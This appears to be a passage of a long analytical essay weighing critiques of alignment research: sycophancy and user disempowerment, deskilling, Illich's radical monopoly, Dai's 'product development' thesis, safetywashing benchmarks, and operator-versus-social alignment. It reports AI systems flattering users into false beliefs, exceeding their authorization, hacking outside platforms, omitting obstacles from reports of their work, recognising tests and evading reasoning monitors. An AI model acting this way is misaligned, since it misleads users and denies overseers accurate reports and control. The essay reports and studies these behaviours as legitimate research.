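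The researchers did look for dependence within single conversations, and examined 3,850 conversations in which it seemed moderate or severe. Some of these users asked whether they should shower or eat first. In roughly a quarter of the cases, the user's other sources of support had collapsed, but this may well be why they turned to the chatbot in the first place.

These figures would not include the bookkeeper, because Sharma and colleagues hold that losing a skill is not disempowering in itself. They give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. Their study is therefore evidence about judgment rather than skill. It also concerns individuals, not the gradual loss of human influence over whole institutions that some researchers fear.

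### What users reward

Anthropic also keeps conversations that users marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 of these, dating from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, whether the potential concerned beliefs, value judgments or actions.

When there were signs of actual harm, ratings depended on the kind of harm. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, while those whose actions or value judgments seemed to have been harmed gave ratings far below average. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the classifier treated regret as a sign of harm to actions and value judgments, and people who regret following advice naturally rate it badly. The result is still awkward for anyone who trains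 on ratings, because users give low ratings for harm they notice, but those who have come to believe something false don't know it and may be grateful for the conversation.

Users rated whole conversations and nobody offered them an alternative, so the ratings don't show that they would have liked a more careful answer less. Sharma and colleagues also allow that some people may have a lasting wish to defer to someone else, in which case the ratings accurately record what they want.

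To test whether this preference reaches the model, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invite a disempowering answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each prompt 32 times, and a preference model (also called a reward model) trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness selected the highest-scoring answer from samples of different sizes. If the preference model favoured disempowering answers, their share of the selected answers should have risen with sample size. The share hardly rose or fell.

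Raw user ratings favour disempowering conversations, but the preference model that Anthropic tested, which is much closer to what a developer uses in training, does not strongly favour them. This weakens the critics' case. The model doesn't discourage such conversations either, though, as one might expect from a model trained to favour honest and harmless answers. Noise in the classifier that judged the answers could have hidden a modest effect.

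An episode at OpenAI suggests that giving users' ratings more influence can make a model more sycophantic. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI said afterwards that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. This comes close to demonstrating the first link in the chain, but OpenAI had made several changes at once, so the ratings may not have been the only cause. The episode also depended on a choice that the company was able to reverse.

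### From approval to trust and further use

Experiments give fairly good evidence that flattery affects people. In a 2025 study that Sharma and colleagues cite, Cheng and colleagues found that a sycophantic model made people facing real conflicts with others less willing to repair the relationship. The same sycophantic behaviour that made the advice worse also increased participants' trust in the model and their willingness to use it again, which supports the middle of the chain.

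The title of that paper says that sycophantic AI "promotes dependence", which is a strong word for the result. Wanting to use a product again after a short trial is ordinary customer satisfaction. Critics worry about dependence in which a person becomes less able or willing to manage without the product, and an experiment of this kind is too short to show that.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, try to work out the longer-term effects with mathematics. The three work at Google DeepMind. They represent a user's values as a point V in an abstract space, and her assistant's picture of those values as another point, M. The closer the two are, the more she trusts the assistant and the more likely she is to use it:

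$$P(\text{use}) = e^{-\gamma \lVert V - M \rVert^2}$$

Here γ sets how quickly a mismatch puts her off. At every step the assistant also pulls her values towards its picture of them:

$$\Delta V_{\text{AI}} = \alpha\,(M - V)$$

The assistant builds that picture of her from her past behaviour, so the picture is always out of date. A large α therefore keeps her close to how she used to be.

How well she does depends on a third point, E, which stands for the values that suit her circumstances. Her benefit shrinks with her distance from E, by a formula of the same shape. Suppose she and her assistant agree perfectly, but both are 2 units from E. With the constants set to 1, she uses the assistant all the time, although each of them gets less than 2 percent of the possible benefit. She has no reason to stop, because her trust depends only on whether the assistant agrees with her. Tomašev and colleagues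 call this a "trust trap".

The model makes the critics' worry precise but can't confirm it, because Tomašev and colleagues built in the assumption that agreement produces trust. They mention that in reality people's use would also depend on how capable the assistant is. A user whose assistant kept giving her bad advice might eventually notice, even if it agreed with her politics.

The best-known trial of heavy use also leaves open whether heavy use makes people lonelier. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026), a paper on neglected risks of AI, describes how Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab worked with OpenAI to follow nearly 1,000 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it were lonelier, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants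 largely decided for themselves how long to chat. The trial's most quoted result is therefore a correlation, which may arise simply because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

Chalkidis and Søgaard also report on a survey by Marriott and Pitardi of almost 600 people who use AI friendship apps. The more agreeable users found their AI friend, the more addicted they seemed to be. Users also seemed more addicted when the AI friend was always available and appeared warm and sentient, and when they were lonely or feared other people's judgment. Training for approval might explain the agreeableness and some of the warmth, but a chatbot is always available because it is software. Companies can also give it a name, a voice and a memory of past conversations to increase engagement, with or without RLHF.

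Another survey, by Zhou and Zhang, covered 529 members of Chinese online knowledge communities and found that emotional attachment was the main predictor of addiction. Personalization and human-like qualities both contributed to it. Zhou and Zhang nevertheless advise companies to strengthen such features, as Chalkidis and Søgaard note with some exasperation. This advice openly recommends designing for engagement, and critics who blame alignment researchers for such design are blaming the wrong people.

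### Skills lost to any useful tool

The last link, from heavy use to weaker skills, has some of the best evidence, but most of that evidence would apply to any tool that works. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a study in which doctors who had got used to AI assistance during colonoscopies became substantially worse at performing them without it. The doctors lost skill even though such systems, which mark suspicious tissue on a screen, don't converse and aren't trained to please them.

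Studies of language models show a similar pattern. In a trial with almost 1,000 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, those with an AI assistant did better on data-science tasks but were less able to answer technical questions about those tasks. They were also more confident in the AI's abilities. Shen and Tamkin studied 52 novice software engineers and found that those with AI help understood the concepts less well and were worse at debugging, without being significantly faster. Kosmyna and colleagues had people write essays with a language model, a search engine or neither, and those who used the language model had trouble recalling parts of their essays.

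Other often-cited results are weaker. A survey of more than 600 people and another of more than 300 knowledge workers both linked reliance on AI to less critical thinking, but neither can show which came first. For example, someone who dislikes thinking hard about a report will presumably give more of it to an AI.

Losing a skill also matters less in some cases than in others. Chalkidis and Søgaard accept that a calculator does little or no harm to adults who already know arithmetic. An experienced bookkeeper who has the assistant find her £270 is probably fine too. But the consultants were learning something new, which is when people most need practice.

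Training for approval may still make the problem worse. Shen and Tamkin saw the most harm when engineers used the assistant passively, and Chalkidis and Søgaard cite research on students that also found different effects depending on whether people engaged critically with AI or just took its output. How people use an assistant depends partly on how it answers, so if raters prefer finished answers, training steers people towards passive use. This seems plausible, but these studies compare people with AI to people without it. To isolate the effect of approval training, researchers would need to compare two versions of the same model, one that finishes the task and one that coaches, and test people on their own afterwards.

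Comparing an assistant with the raw language model it was built from would not be enough to show that training for approval causes dependence. People would no doubt depend less on a model that rambled and did not follow their instructions, but this would show only that people rely more on useful tools.

### Illich's two thresholds

Some social theorists would say this is exactly the problem. Ivan Illich, a social critic known for his attack on compulsory schooling, argued in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) that a tool can harm a society through its success. He used "tool" broadly enough to cover hospitals and school systems as well as machines. He thought major institutions pass two thresholds, which he called "watersheds".

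Illich's main example is medicine. He places the first watershed around 1913, when a patient with a standard disease began to have a better than even chance of getting effective treatment from a trained doctor. Clean water, aspirin and quinine brought measurable benefits. He places the second watershed in the mid-1950s, when further growth in professional care began to cause more suffering than it relieved. Doctors bred drug-resistant microbes and prolonged dying, and as the profession took over the care of the sick, families lost the ability to provide it. Illich says his argument doesn't depend on the exact years.

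Past the second threshold, a tool may establish what Illich calls a radical monopoly. In an ordinary monopoly, one company controls a market, so a thirsty person can buy only Coca-Cola but can still drink water. A radical monopoly is "the dominance of one type of product rather than the dominance of one brand", and under it people cannot do without the product. In Los Angeles, cars pushed homes and workplaces so far apart that people could hardly get around on foot, whether the cars were Fords or Chevrolets. Illich also says that Mexican families used to handle nearly everything after a death themselves, except for digging the grave and blessing the body. In the 1960s funeral homes gained control of new cemeteries and sold package deals, and by the time he wrote, legislators were making the undertaker compulsory.

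If assistants became a radical monopoly, neither competition between OpenAI and Anthropic nor a better-behaved model would help. Illich describes a close parallel in which consumers who discover that cars are unsafe organize to demand safer ones. When they succeed, people trust cars more and society depends on them more heavily, which leaves those who would rather walk worse off. On this view, alignment researchers resemble the engineers who fit seat belts, because their work benefits each user but also helps make it impossible for anyone to manage without the product.

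Whether any AI system has gone this far is a separate question. The most convincing cases are those where an institution removes the alternative. *Normativity and Productivism* (2026) considers AI tools that translate sign language for deaf people, and calls a radical monopoly very likely because institutions introduce these tools instead of human interpreters. A deaf person whose hospital has dismissed its interpreters can't choose to do without the software. This is a forecast, but its steps are easy to follow and could be checked.

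A general chatbot is harder to fit into Illich's idea of a radical monopoly. People who ask Claude what to text their partners can still write their own messages. They could lose that freedom in practice if employers began to expect everyone to work at the speed of someone with an assistant, but then the pressure would come from employers. Quinton and Stefani, in *Conviviality for Digital Degrowth*, are sympathetic to Illich and find a radical monopoly in digital technology as a whole, but they admit that the limits for any particular digital technology are an open question. Illich approved of the telephone, so he did not object to complexity alone. He thought that a community could not define an intolerable monopoly in advance and would usually discover one too late. That may be true, but it makes his theory very hard to test while there is still time to act on it.

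*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) endorses AI as a specialized tool that people use to solve specific problems, and rejects autonomous agents that make decisions for them. This distinction would exclude a system that manages someone's finances unasked, but it would not help the bookkeeper, whose assistant is clearly a tool, or the users whose persecution stories Claude confirmed, since they were only chatting.

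### The claim that the work has been done

*The AI Alignment Trap* (Davies, 2026) applies the argument most directly to alignment. Gareth Davies, a lawyer who manages commercial and legal risk for an Australian air traffic programme, complains that people around him accept AI output without applying judgment. He argues that alignment makes this worse because "it tells the user the work has already been done for them". If a company presents its model as validated and safe, a rational user will check the answers less carefully. Over time, the user loses the habit of checking, which then seems to justify even more protection. He says that we train lawyers to exercise judgment and don't try to align law libraries.

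His main example, lawyers who gave courts precedents that an AI had invented, doesn't fit his theory very well. The lawyers trusted a system that stated falsehoods, and making models honest is one goal of alignment research. There is also no sign that talk of alignment influenced them, and a confident, well-written paragraph may be enough to make a busy person stop checking.

Davies has better support for his claim that people become less vigilant as a tool becomes more reliable, a well-known effect called automation bias. But this effect applies to every kind of reliability. A study could fairly easily test whether the word "aligned" adds to it by giving people the same flawed answers with and without an assurance that the system is safe, and counting the errors they catch. Davies argues from professional experience and offers no data.

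He also doesn't want developers to stop shaping how models behave, but he disagrees about what they should aim for. He wants a system that shows its uncertainty, raises counter-arguments and prompts people to think before they act. A developer would have to train a model to do this, and would probably call the work alignment.

### If sycophancy is already misalignment

Alignment researchers can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that flattery is itself misalignment, and that they were measuring sycophancy before most critics took it up. Mrinank Sharma, who led the disempowerment study, also led a study of sycophancy in 2023, two years before OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update.

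This is right as a point about definitions. A model can also be persuasive without being agreeable. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A language model could therefore have responded differently than Claude did to the people who thought they were under surveillance.

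It is unclear whether developers have fixed the problem since they began to measure it. OpenAI withdrew the offending update and said it would test for sycophancy before future releases. The record at Anthropic is less encouraging. Among the user-rated conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 percent. Sharma and colleagues decline to name a cause. The rise came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it was gradual. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or different users may have started to leave ratings. A shift in conversation topics can't fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics.

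Besides ratings, many developers now train on artificial examples based on written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which warns against fostering reliance that a person would not endorse on reflection. Severe cases were rare in the conversations from December 2025, which involved a model that had already received a good deal of such training. Without a comparable count for earlier models in ordinary use, it's hard to say how much the training contributed.

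The reply is weaker when applied to the loss of skills. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the proceedings of leading AI conferences for 2025 and found 10 papers on cognitive and mental health among some 18,000. They found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling. They also looked through technical documents that seven American and Chinese developers had published since 2022, and found these topics distinctly underplayed there too. They searched for keywords, and only in the titles and abstracts of the conference papers, so they will have missed work that uses other terms. Still, the absence of papers on deskilling is striking, because researchers in medicine and education have been studying it for years.

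Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for the neglect of deskilling. Toxic text is visible in a single answer, whereas deskilling appears only over many conversations. The law requires attention to discrimination and illegal content. Companies also have little incentive to encourage people to use their products less. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that these explanations rest heavily on their own perception of the field.

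Sturgeon and colleagues (2025) created HumanAgencyBench, a benchmark of how often assistants support human agency, for example by encouraging users to learn or by leaving important decisions to them. They found low to moderate support, which varied a lot between developers and did not consistently improve as models became more capable. The benchmark gives developers a target that ordinary helpfulness ratings don't, but it scores only what the assistant writes, so it can't show whether users learned anything.

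Changing the behaviour itself may be easy. Chalkidis and Søgaard asked DeepSeek V3.2, an openly available Chinese model, for a recipe, and it gave a long, complete answer. When they told it to involve the user, it asked questions that made her think about what she wanted. They call this "critical AI feedback", and they think developers should train models to give it and should also encourage people to take breaks from their assistants. They doubt companies will do this voluntarily, so they call for public information campaigns and regulation.

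A person who only wants a recipe may find this infuriating. An assistant that withholds the answer for her own good replaces her wishes with its developer's idea of a capable person, which is close to what Sharma and colleagues mean by disempowerment. They discuss a less paternalistic option, where the assistant asks for the user's consent before making a value judgment for her. An assistant could do the same with skills, asking the bookkeeper once whether she wants to learn to find such errors or only wants them fixed, and remembering her answer. Researchers could then give some new bookkeepers this version and others the usual one, and after six months test how well each group finds errors in a ledger without an assistant.

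## Alignment research as product development

In *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023), Jessica Dai, then a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, argued that most of what the leading AI companies call alignment amounts to training models on approval, which shows a company what its customers like. The essay first appeared in Reboot, a publication she co-founded, and then in The Gradient. Dai worries that alignment work often becomes "product development in disguise". In her account, companies present the work as protection against catastrophe, but it produces a chatbot that people will pay for.

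### Dai's argument

Dai starts from the fact that OpenAI and Anthropic have to sell products. They may also be doing research, and perhaps even building superintelligence, but their products carry liability and have to win market share. She thinks most people at OpenAI are sincere, and she doesn't accuse anyone of greed. But an organisation's objectives differ from those of its staff, and she expects revenue to influence its decisions about governance and technology whatever the staff believe.

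Her next premise is that preference training suits this need almost perfectly. She remarks that focus groups were the original reinforcement learning with human feedback. It is easier to choose values for a generally useful product than values that would somehow prevent a catastrophe, and easier to take a rough average of what people think those values mean than to deal with their disagreements. She considers "helpful, honest, harmless" a reasonable standard for a chatbot and observes that it was Claude's biggest selling point.

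She then argues that this training mostly changes how a model sounds. When she asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, they described "Mei Ling" and "Mei Chen", both shy, studious and diligent. Neither chatbot used a slur, but both repeated the stereotype. Even in Anthropic's written principles, the test was which response "indicates" or "implies" that the AI has good goals, and a system with bad goals could pass it by writing the right sentence.

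Dai concludes from these premises that building a product people will buy and preventing extinction are different problems, and that companies under market pressure will probably work on the product. She finds it "a bit too coincidental" that the major research directions are so well designed for building better products.

She allows that a company might manage both tasks. She does not ask OpenAI, Anthropic or anyone else to stop doing alignment research, and she does not say the problems are easy or that the methods will never reduce concrete harms. Her argument covers the training of assistants. In a footnote she sets aside interpretability (the study of how models work inside), robustness and monitoring because the technical work there is substantively different, so much of the research on catastrophe falls outside her argument.

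Within that scope, the coincidence Dai describes is a reason for suspicion but little more. A feature can both help sell a product and make it safer, as good brakes do for cars. Her argument that preference training does not protect anyone from catastrophe depends on her claim that it changes only the surface. Two anecdotes about a student called Mei can't establish that claim for systems much more capable than those of 2023.

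### What preference training did for GPT-3

Her claim that preference training makes better products has much stronger support. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team built InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank the model's outputs. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and nearly half of these were requests to generate text, such as a short story.

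The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. In tasks such as summarizing a text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3's.

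The improvement took relatively little computation. The final stage of training the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. Ouyang and colleagues drew a business conclusion from this, that investing in the alignment of existing models was at the time more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers had.

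They also gave a safety reason to welcome the commercial appeal. Alignment methods can make a model worse at some tasks, a loss that researchers call an "alignment tax". InstructGPT initially did worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests, and the team recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training data back in. Companies may not adopt a method with a high alignment tax, and future systems may then go without it.

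But the paper also contains much of Dai's case. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were implicitly aligning the model to what OpenAI's customers valued, and that a customer might want to maximize the time people spend on its platform even though those people may not want this. They wrote that perhaps the models' greatest limitation was that they usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. They also accepted that their work on current models did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman ones.

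One example from Ouyang and colleagues fits Dai's complaint about surfaces very well. When prompted to explain why it is important to eat socks after meditating, GPT-3 generated a rambling answer about the flavour of the awakened mind. InstructGPT's output was orderly prose claiming that "some experts believe" a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. This answer is false but reads much better. Ouyang and colleagues picked the prompt to show a weakness, so we can't infer from it how often such answers occurred.

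"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (Ouyang et al., 2022) notes in a footnote that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data before deploying them. It distinguishes this practice from its own work by purpose, since a company wants a model that does well at its particular task, whereas the paper aimed to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. But the training procedure can be identical, so nobody could tell from the finished model which purpose it served.

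### When capability passes for safety

If better products and safer systems are different things, it should be possible to measure them separately. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, most of whom worked at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, investigated whether researchers had been doing this. They define "safetywashing" as passing off work as safety research when it improves safety no more than it improves everything else. Their main worry is that a company could train a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety.

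They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics and medical knowledge. They then computed the weighted combination of these scores that differed most between models, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, and called the result a model's capabilities score. Next they ranked the models by this score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means identical rankings, zero means no relation, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark. For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average.

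| What a good score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Gives answers that people tend to prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Wins users' votes against other chatbots | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Recognizes everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Answers hard science questions, used in research on supervising strong models | GPQA | 77.7% |
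| Treats groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resists jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks were closely tied to general capability, including both of those that measure alignment with human preferences. This part of the results supports Dai. Ren and colleagues mention an argument that current alignment research is "business alignment", because it reduces human values to preferences about tasks such as completing code and editing copy. They list it among "dubious intuitive arguments", since they distrust verbal reasoning on both sides of such questions, but their measurements are largely consistent with it.

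Safetywashing doesn't require bad faith. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70 percent of the days when she predicts a 70 percent chance of rain, and researchers want language models to be calibrated in the same way. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. It splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} + \text{average of } p(1-p)$$

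If a perfectly calibrated model is right with frequency p at a given level of confidence, its expected Brier score at that level is p(1 − p). Suppose one model is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time, while another is always 95 percent confident and right 95 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.24 and the second about 0.05, so the more accurate model appears five times better calibrated. Among the language models that Ren and colleagues tested, the correlation between Brier scores and accuracy was 95.5 percent. When they measured calibration error alone, its correlation with accuracy was about 20 percent.

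Ren and colleagues also describe less innocent cases. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, has a section of questions with clear answers, which its creators included only to contrast with the ambiguous ones. Scores on these questions mostly rise with a model's capability, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result. Ren and colleagues suggest that public relations, the wish to please grantmakers, and a habit of counting whatever a safety team publishes as safety work all encourage this. They did not test these explanations.

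Their results don't show that preference training is merely a way of increasing capability. The models in the table had all had some training as assistants, so they probably differed more in size and general ability than in whether anyone had aligned them, and a correlation across them will mostly reflect size and ability. In the InstructGPT study, Ouyang and colleagues compared models of the same size and still found that preference training had a large effect. The two findings are compatible if preference training and scale both make answers more pleasing. In that case, a developer with a high score on MT-Bench can claim credit for alignment when most of the gain came from a larger model.

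In the lower half of the table, more capable models were more sycophantic and knew more about dangerous weapons, so a company can't solve those problems just by building a stronger model. The weapons result is nearly true by definition, because the benchmark penalizes knowledge. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly notes that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 merely because it can help design a weapon. The paper adds that safety arises from how a system interacts with its users and setting, so a test of the model alone can miss it.

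Ren and colleagues worked with the chatbots of 2024. Since then, companies have begun to sell agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and researchers have written new benchmarks for them. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of these benchmarks, cites a comparison of 12 models on four agent-safety benchmarks whose results agreed poorly with one another. Its own analysis found almost no relation between how rarely a model completed harmful tasks and how well it recognized harmless behaviour in records of what agents had done, though this result was unstable for small groups of models. A company that wants to call its agent safe can therefore probably find a test that supports the claim.

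### Christiano's replies

Paul Christiano co-authored the InstructGPT paper and ran the OpenAI team that produced it. His argument that alignment is distinct from its near-term applications is a direct answer to Dai, because the technical problem would remain even if no one sold chatbots.

He also defends the decision to develop RLHF. He says that when he began, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. He was more interested in what would go wrong with the method once systems became too capable for people to evaluate, but hardly anyone would work on fixing a technique that nobody had made to work. He argues that more ambitious proposals, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also learn from expensive judgments, and that by building the simple version, researchers could learn which of their fears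 were justified.

His account also shows how close the research was to product development. In 2017 he considered using artificial feedback, which would have been enough to demonstrate the idea, but his manager Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more compelling. The team later applied the method to language models and refined it until it seemed ready for production. Some members then began to put it into OpenAI's products, and that effort became a separate team. Everyone involved knew that the same work served both research and product development.

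Christiano thinks the commercial effect was small. He guesses that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He reasons partly that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well as RLHF. The InstructGPT results suggest that "nearly as well" overstates how well imitation works. When Ouyang and colleagues compared two versions of the 175-billion-parameter model, contractors preferred the RLHF version to the one trained only by imitation about 73 percent of the time. That figure measures how often people preferred an answer, not how strongly, so the difference may still have been worth little money.

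His second defence doesn't depend on the size of the effect. He thinks trying to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want is like opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones. Holding AI back this way might work for a while, but people would underestimate what the systems could do, and the change would be more abrupt when they found out.

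Dai objects to companies treating progress on their products as progress against catastrophe. She doesn't claim that RLHF should never have existed, which is the view these replies refute. Christiano shares her objection. He writes that improving or studying RLHF is not automatically alignment research, and that researchers should have to argue that their work addresses an important failure. He favours work such as getting correct answers from a model when human supervisors can't easily judge them, and finding cases where a model has learned something that its answers don't reveal. Some of this work would also help a company's sales, but researchers start with a failure they want to prevent.

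### Agreement among people who fear catastrophe

Dai acknowledges that many people worried about extinction strongly criticize OpenAI and Anthropic, and that some share her concern about the companies' focus on products. Ren and colleagues are among them, but their critique goes well beyond hers. They tested two datasets used in research on scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, and found that both simply measure ability. They conclude that many methods developed with such datasets tend to be repackaged ways of making models more capable. They also call alignment theory, the tradition of deriving current research problems from imagined future disasters, a "counterproductive paradigm". Dai wanted researchers to take the catastrophe they talk about more seriously, whereas Ren and colleagues think that theorizing about it has partly misdirected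 the research.

Others in the field argue that RLHF does harm. They say it speeds up AI development and persuades people that alignment is going well when a model has only learned to avoid what its raters dislike. They add that researchers have fewer visible failures to study because the model behaves well on the surface. This last worry resembles Dai's point about chatbots that sound good, but with much higher stakes.

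Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF whenever they want to study the faults it hides. He also thinks companies that ran into embarrassing behaviour would have patched it more crudely, without looking for a deeper cause. His reply is persuasive about research but less so about customers and regulators, who mostly see the finished product.

Casper's point that existential safety and near-term work are not separate could support either side. If they overlap, some product work does protect people, but a company can also cite the overlap whenever someone asks what its alignment team is for.

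### What the companies did in 2026

If Dai is right, we would expect companies to keep the safety measures their customers value and drop those that reduce sales. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

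This fits her prediction about incentives. Research that finds a danger protects people only if someone acts on it, and Anthropic had made its action depend on the state of the AI race. But the pledge was a rule about the company's conduct, so dropping it shows little about whether its research addresses catastrophe. A company that sincerely feared a catastrophe might make the same change if it believed that stopping alone would just let a less careful developer take the lead.

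OpenAI's conduct later in the year seems to support the other side. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that OpenAI decided in August to slow development after one of its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company still launched GPT-6 Astra in September, and its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, shows that alignment had become a selling point. It calls Astra the world's "most intelligent and aligned model" and tells customers they can delegate tasks with greater confidence in its judgment. In a test that OpenAI designed after the attack, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time, while Astra never did.

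That result interests people who fear catastrophe as well as customers, because an agent that ignores its limits is a small version of what they fear. But the company tested its own product, and two models are too few to show whether the improvement came from alignment work or from greater capability.

Later that month OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A company that cared only about next quarter's sales would have been tempted to release it. The decision counts against a crude version of the thesis, in which alignment is mere advertising. It is only weak evidence against Dai's own version, because paying customers would also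 object to giving account access to an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did.

The pause in training is harder to explain as product development. OpenAI stopped training its most capable systems after a series of incidents in which test versions of its models had reached outside platforms online. Bloomberg calls the pause brief, and by mid-November training had resumed, with the models cut off from the internet. A training pause delays products that don't exist yet, whereas ordinary quality control holds back a faulty product. But fear of lawsuits or regulation could also have prompted the pause, and a short pause after actual break-ins is weak evidence of how a company would respond to a danger that had not yet caused it public embarrassment.

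On 17 November, less than two months after holding back GPT-6.1, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it and a cheaper model, Sol, as "a new standard for professional work". The competition was intense. Anthropic was days away from selling shares to the public, according to Bloomberg, and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

On the same day, OpenAI published its safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), whose main findings Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. This is close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. The company therefore released a model that was worse in this respect than the one already on sale, although GPT-6.2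 may still be much better than the version it replaced, and OpenAI deserves credit for reporting the problem.

Other findings are a better test of Dai's thesis, because they concern things customers would hardly notice. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of reasoning. Researchers who fear catastrophe worry about these abilities because they would help a model hide bad aims. Mowshowitz, who thinks OpenAI has no plan to fix the problem, notes that monitors that see both the model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

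OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet to both models. It held back GPT-6.1 for faults that customers would have encountered every day, and released GPT-6.2 with a weakness that mainly matters to the people who oversee it. Dai would predict this pattern, but two decisions are limited evidence, and OpenAI has not published GPT-6.1's results on the same monitoring tests.

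## Aligned AI and the power of the companies that own it

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorization. Correcting that fault makes an agent less likely to break into other people's servers, but also more useful to whoever authorizes its actions. Some critics therefore worry more about alignment research succeeding than failing. They argue that controllable systems strengthen the companies that control them.

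### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, object that people speak of aligning AI with "our" goals without saying whose goals they mean. They call a system directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, meaning whoever creates, runs and controls it. A system is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. They read Christiano's intent alignment as mostly direct alignment, since an operator may want something that hurts other people.

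An agent can be directly aligned without being socially aligned when its actions have externalities, which are uncompensated effects on people who have not agreed to them. Suppose a company tells an agent to do something that benefits the company by 10 and harms other people by 15. A perfectly directly aligned agent does it, and society as a whole loses 5 even though no engineer has made a mistake. Korinek and Balwit also discuss a recommender system that polarizes its users. They call it a failure of social alignment if the developer learns of the polarization and leaves the system running. If the polarization dismays the developer, they call it a failure of direct alignment, because the developer gave the system too narrow a goal.

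Better direct alignment makes the harmful instruction more damaging. An agent that carries it out half the time, and otherwise does nothing, causes an expected loss of 2.5. At 99 percent reliability, the loss is almost 5. But useful instructions also succeed more often. If each of the other requests benefits the company by 10 and harms outsiders by only 4, greater reliability does more good than harm as long as fewer than 6 in 11 requests are harmful. The effect of direct alignment therefore depends on what operators ask for and what they can do without legal penalty.

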